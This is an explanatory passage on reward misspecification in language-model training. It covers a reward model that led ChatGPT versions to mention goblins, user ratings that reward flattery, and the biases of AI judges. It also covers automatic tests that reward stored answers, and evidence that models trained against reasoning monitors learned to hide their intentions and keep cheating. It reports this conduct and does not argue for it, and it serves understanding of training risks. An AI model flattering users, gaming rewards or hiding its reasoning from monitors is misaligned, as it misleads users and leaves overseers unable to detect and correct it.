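In 2026, a misspecified reward led several versions of ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Rogero recounts that OpenAI had created a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and that it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI used their answers to fine-tune new models. None of the models had tampered with the reward model, so securing it better would not have stopped it from favoring those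 answers.

Flattery works the same way. Suppose a user describes a business plan that will probably fail. The intended reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a flattering one, but the user likes flattery and rates the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1. If the model receives the ratings exactly as the user gave them, the observed and implemented rewards agree, but training still favours the flattering answer. The developer needs a different way of judging answers, such as ratings from someone who has checked whether the plan would work.

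Replacing the user with an AI judge does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that the reward then reflects another model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and biases. The trained model can learn to get high ratings from that judge as readily as it learned to get them from people.

Automatic checks for mathematics and code leave less room for opinion, but they cover only part of the work. Checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented explanation as much as careful reasoning. Tests protected from tampering still reward a program that merely stores the expected answers, although generating new test cases for every attempt would make stored answers useless.

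A developer might instead use a monitor to detect cheating and penalise it during training. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. Rogero cites evidence that models trained against monitors of their written reasoning can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating, much as the agent in the block simulator learned to evade its detector. METR suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring system, without penalising the model for being caught.

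That repair works only if there is an exploit to close. When a model flatters its users, there may be none, because the people rating it may be giving exactly the scores they intend to give.
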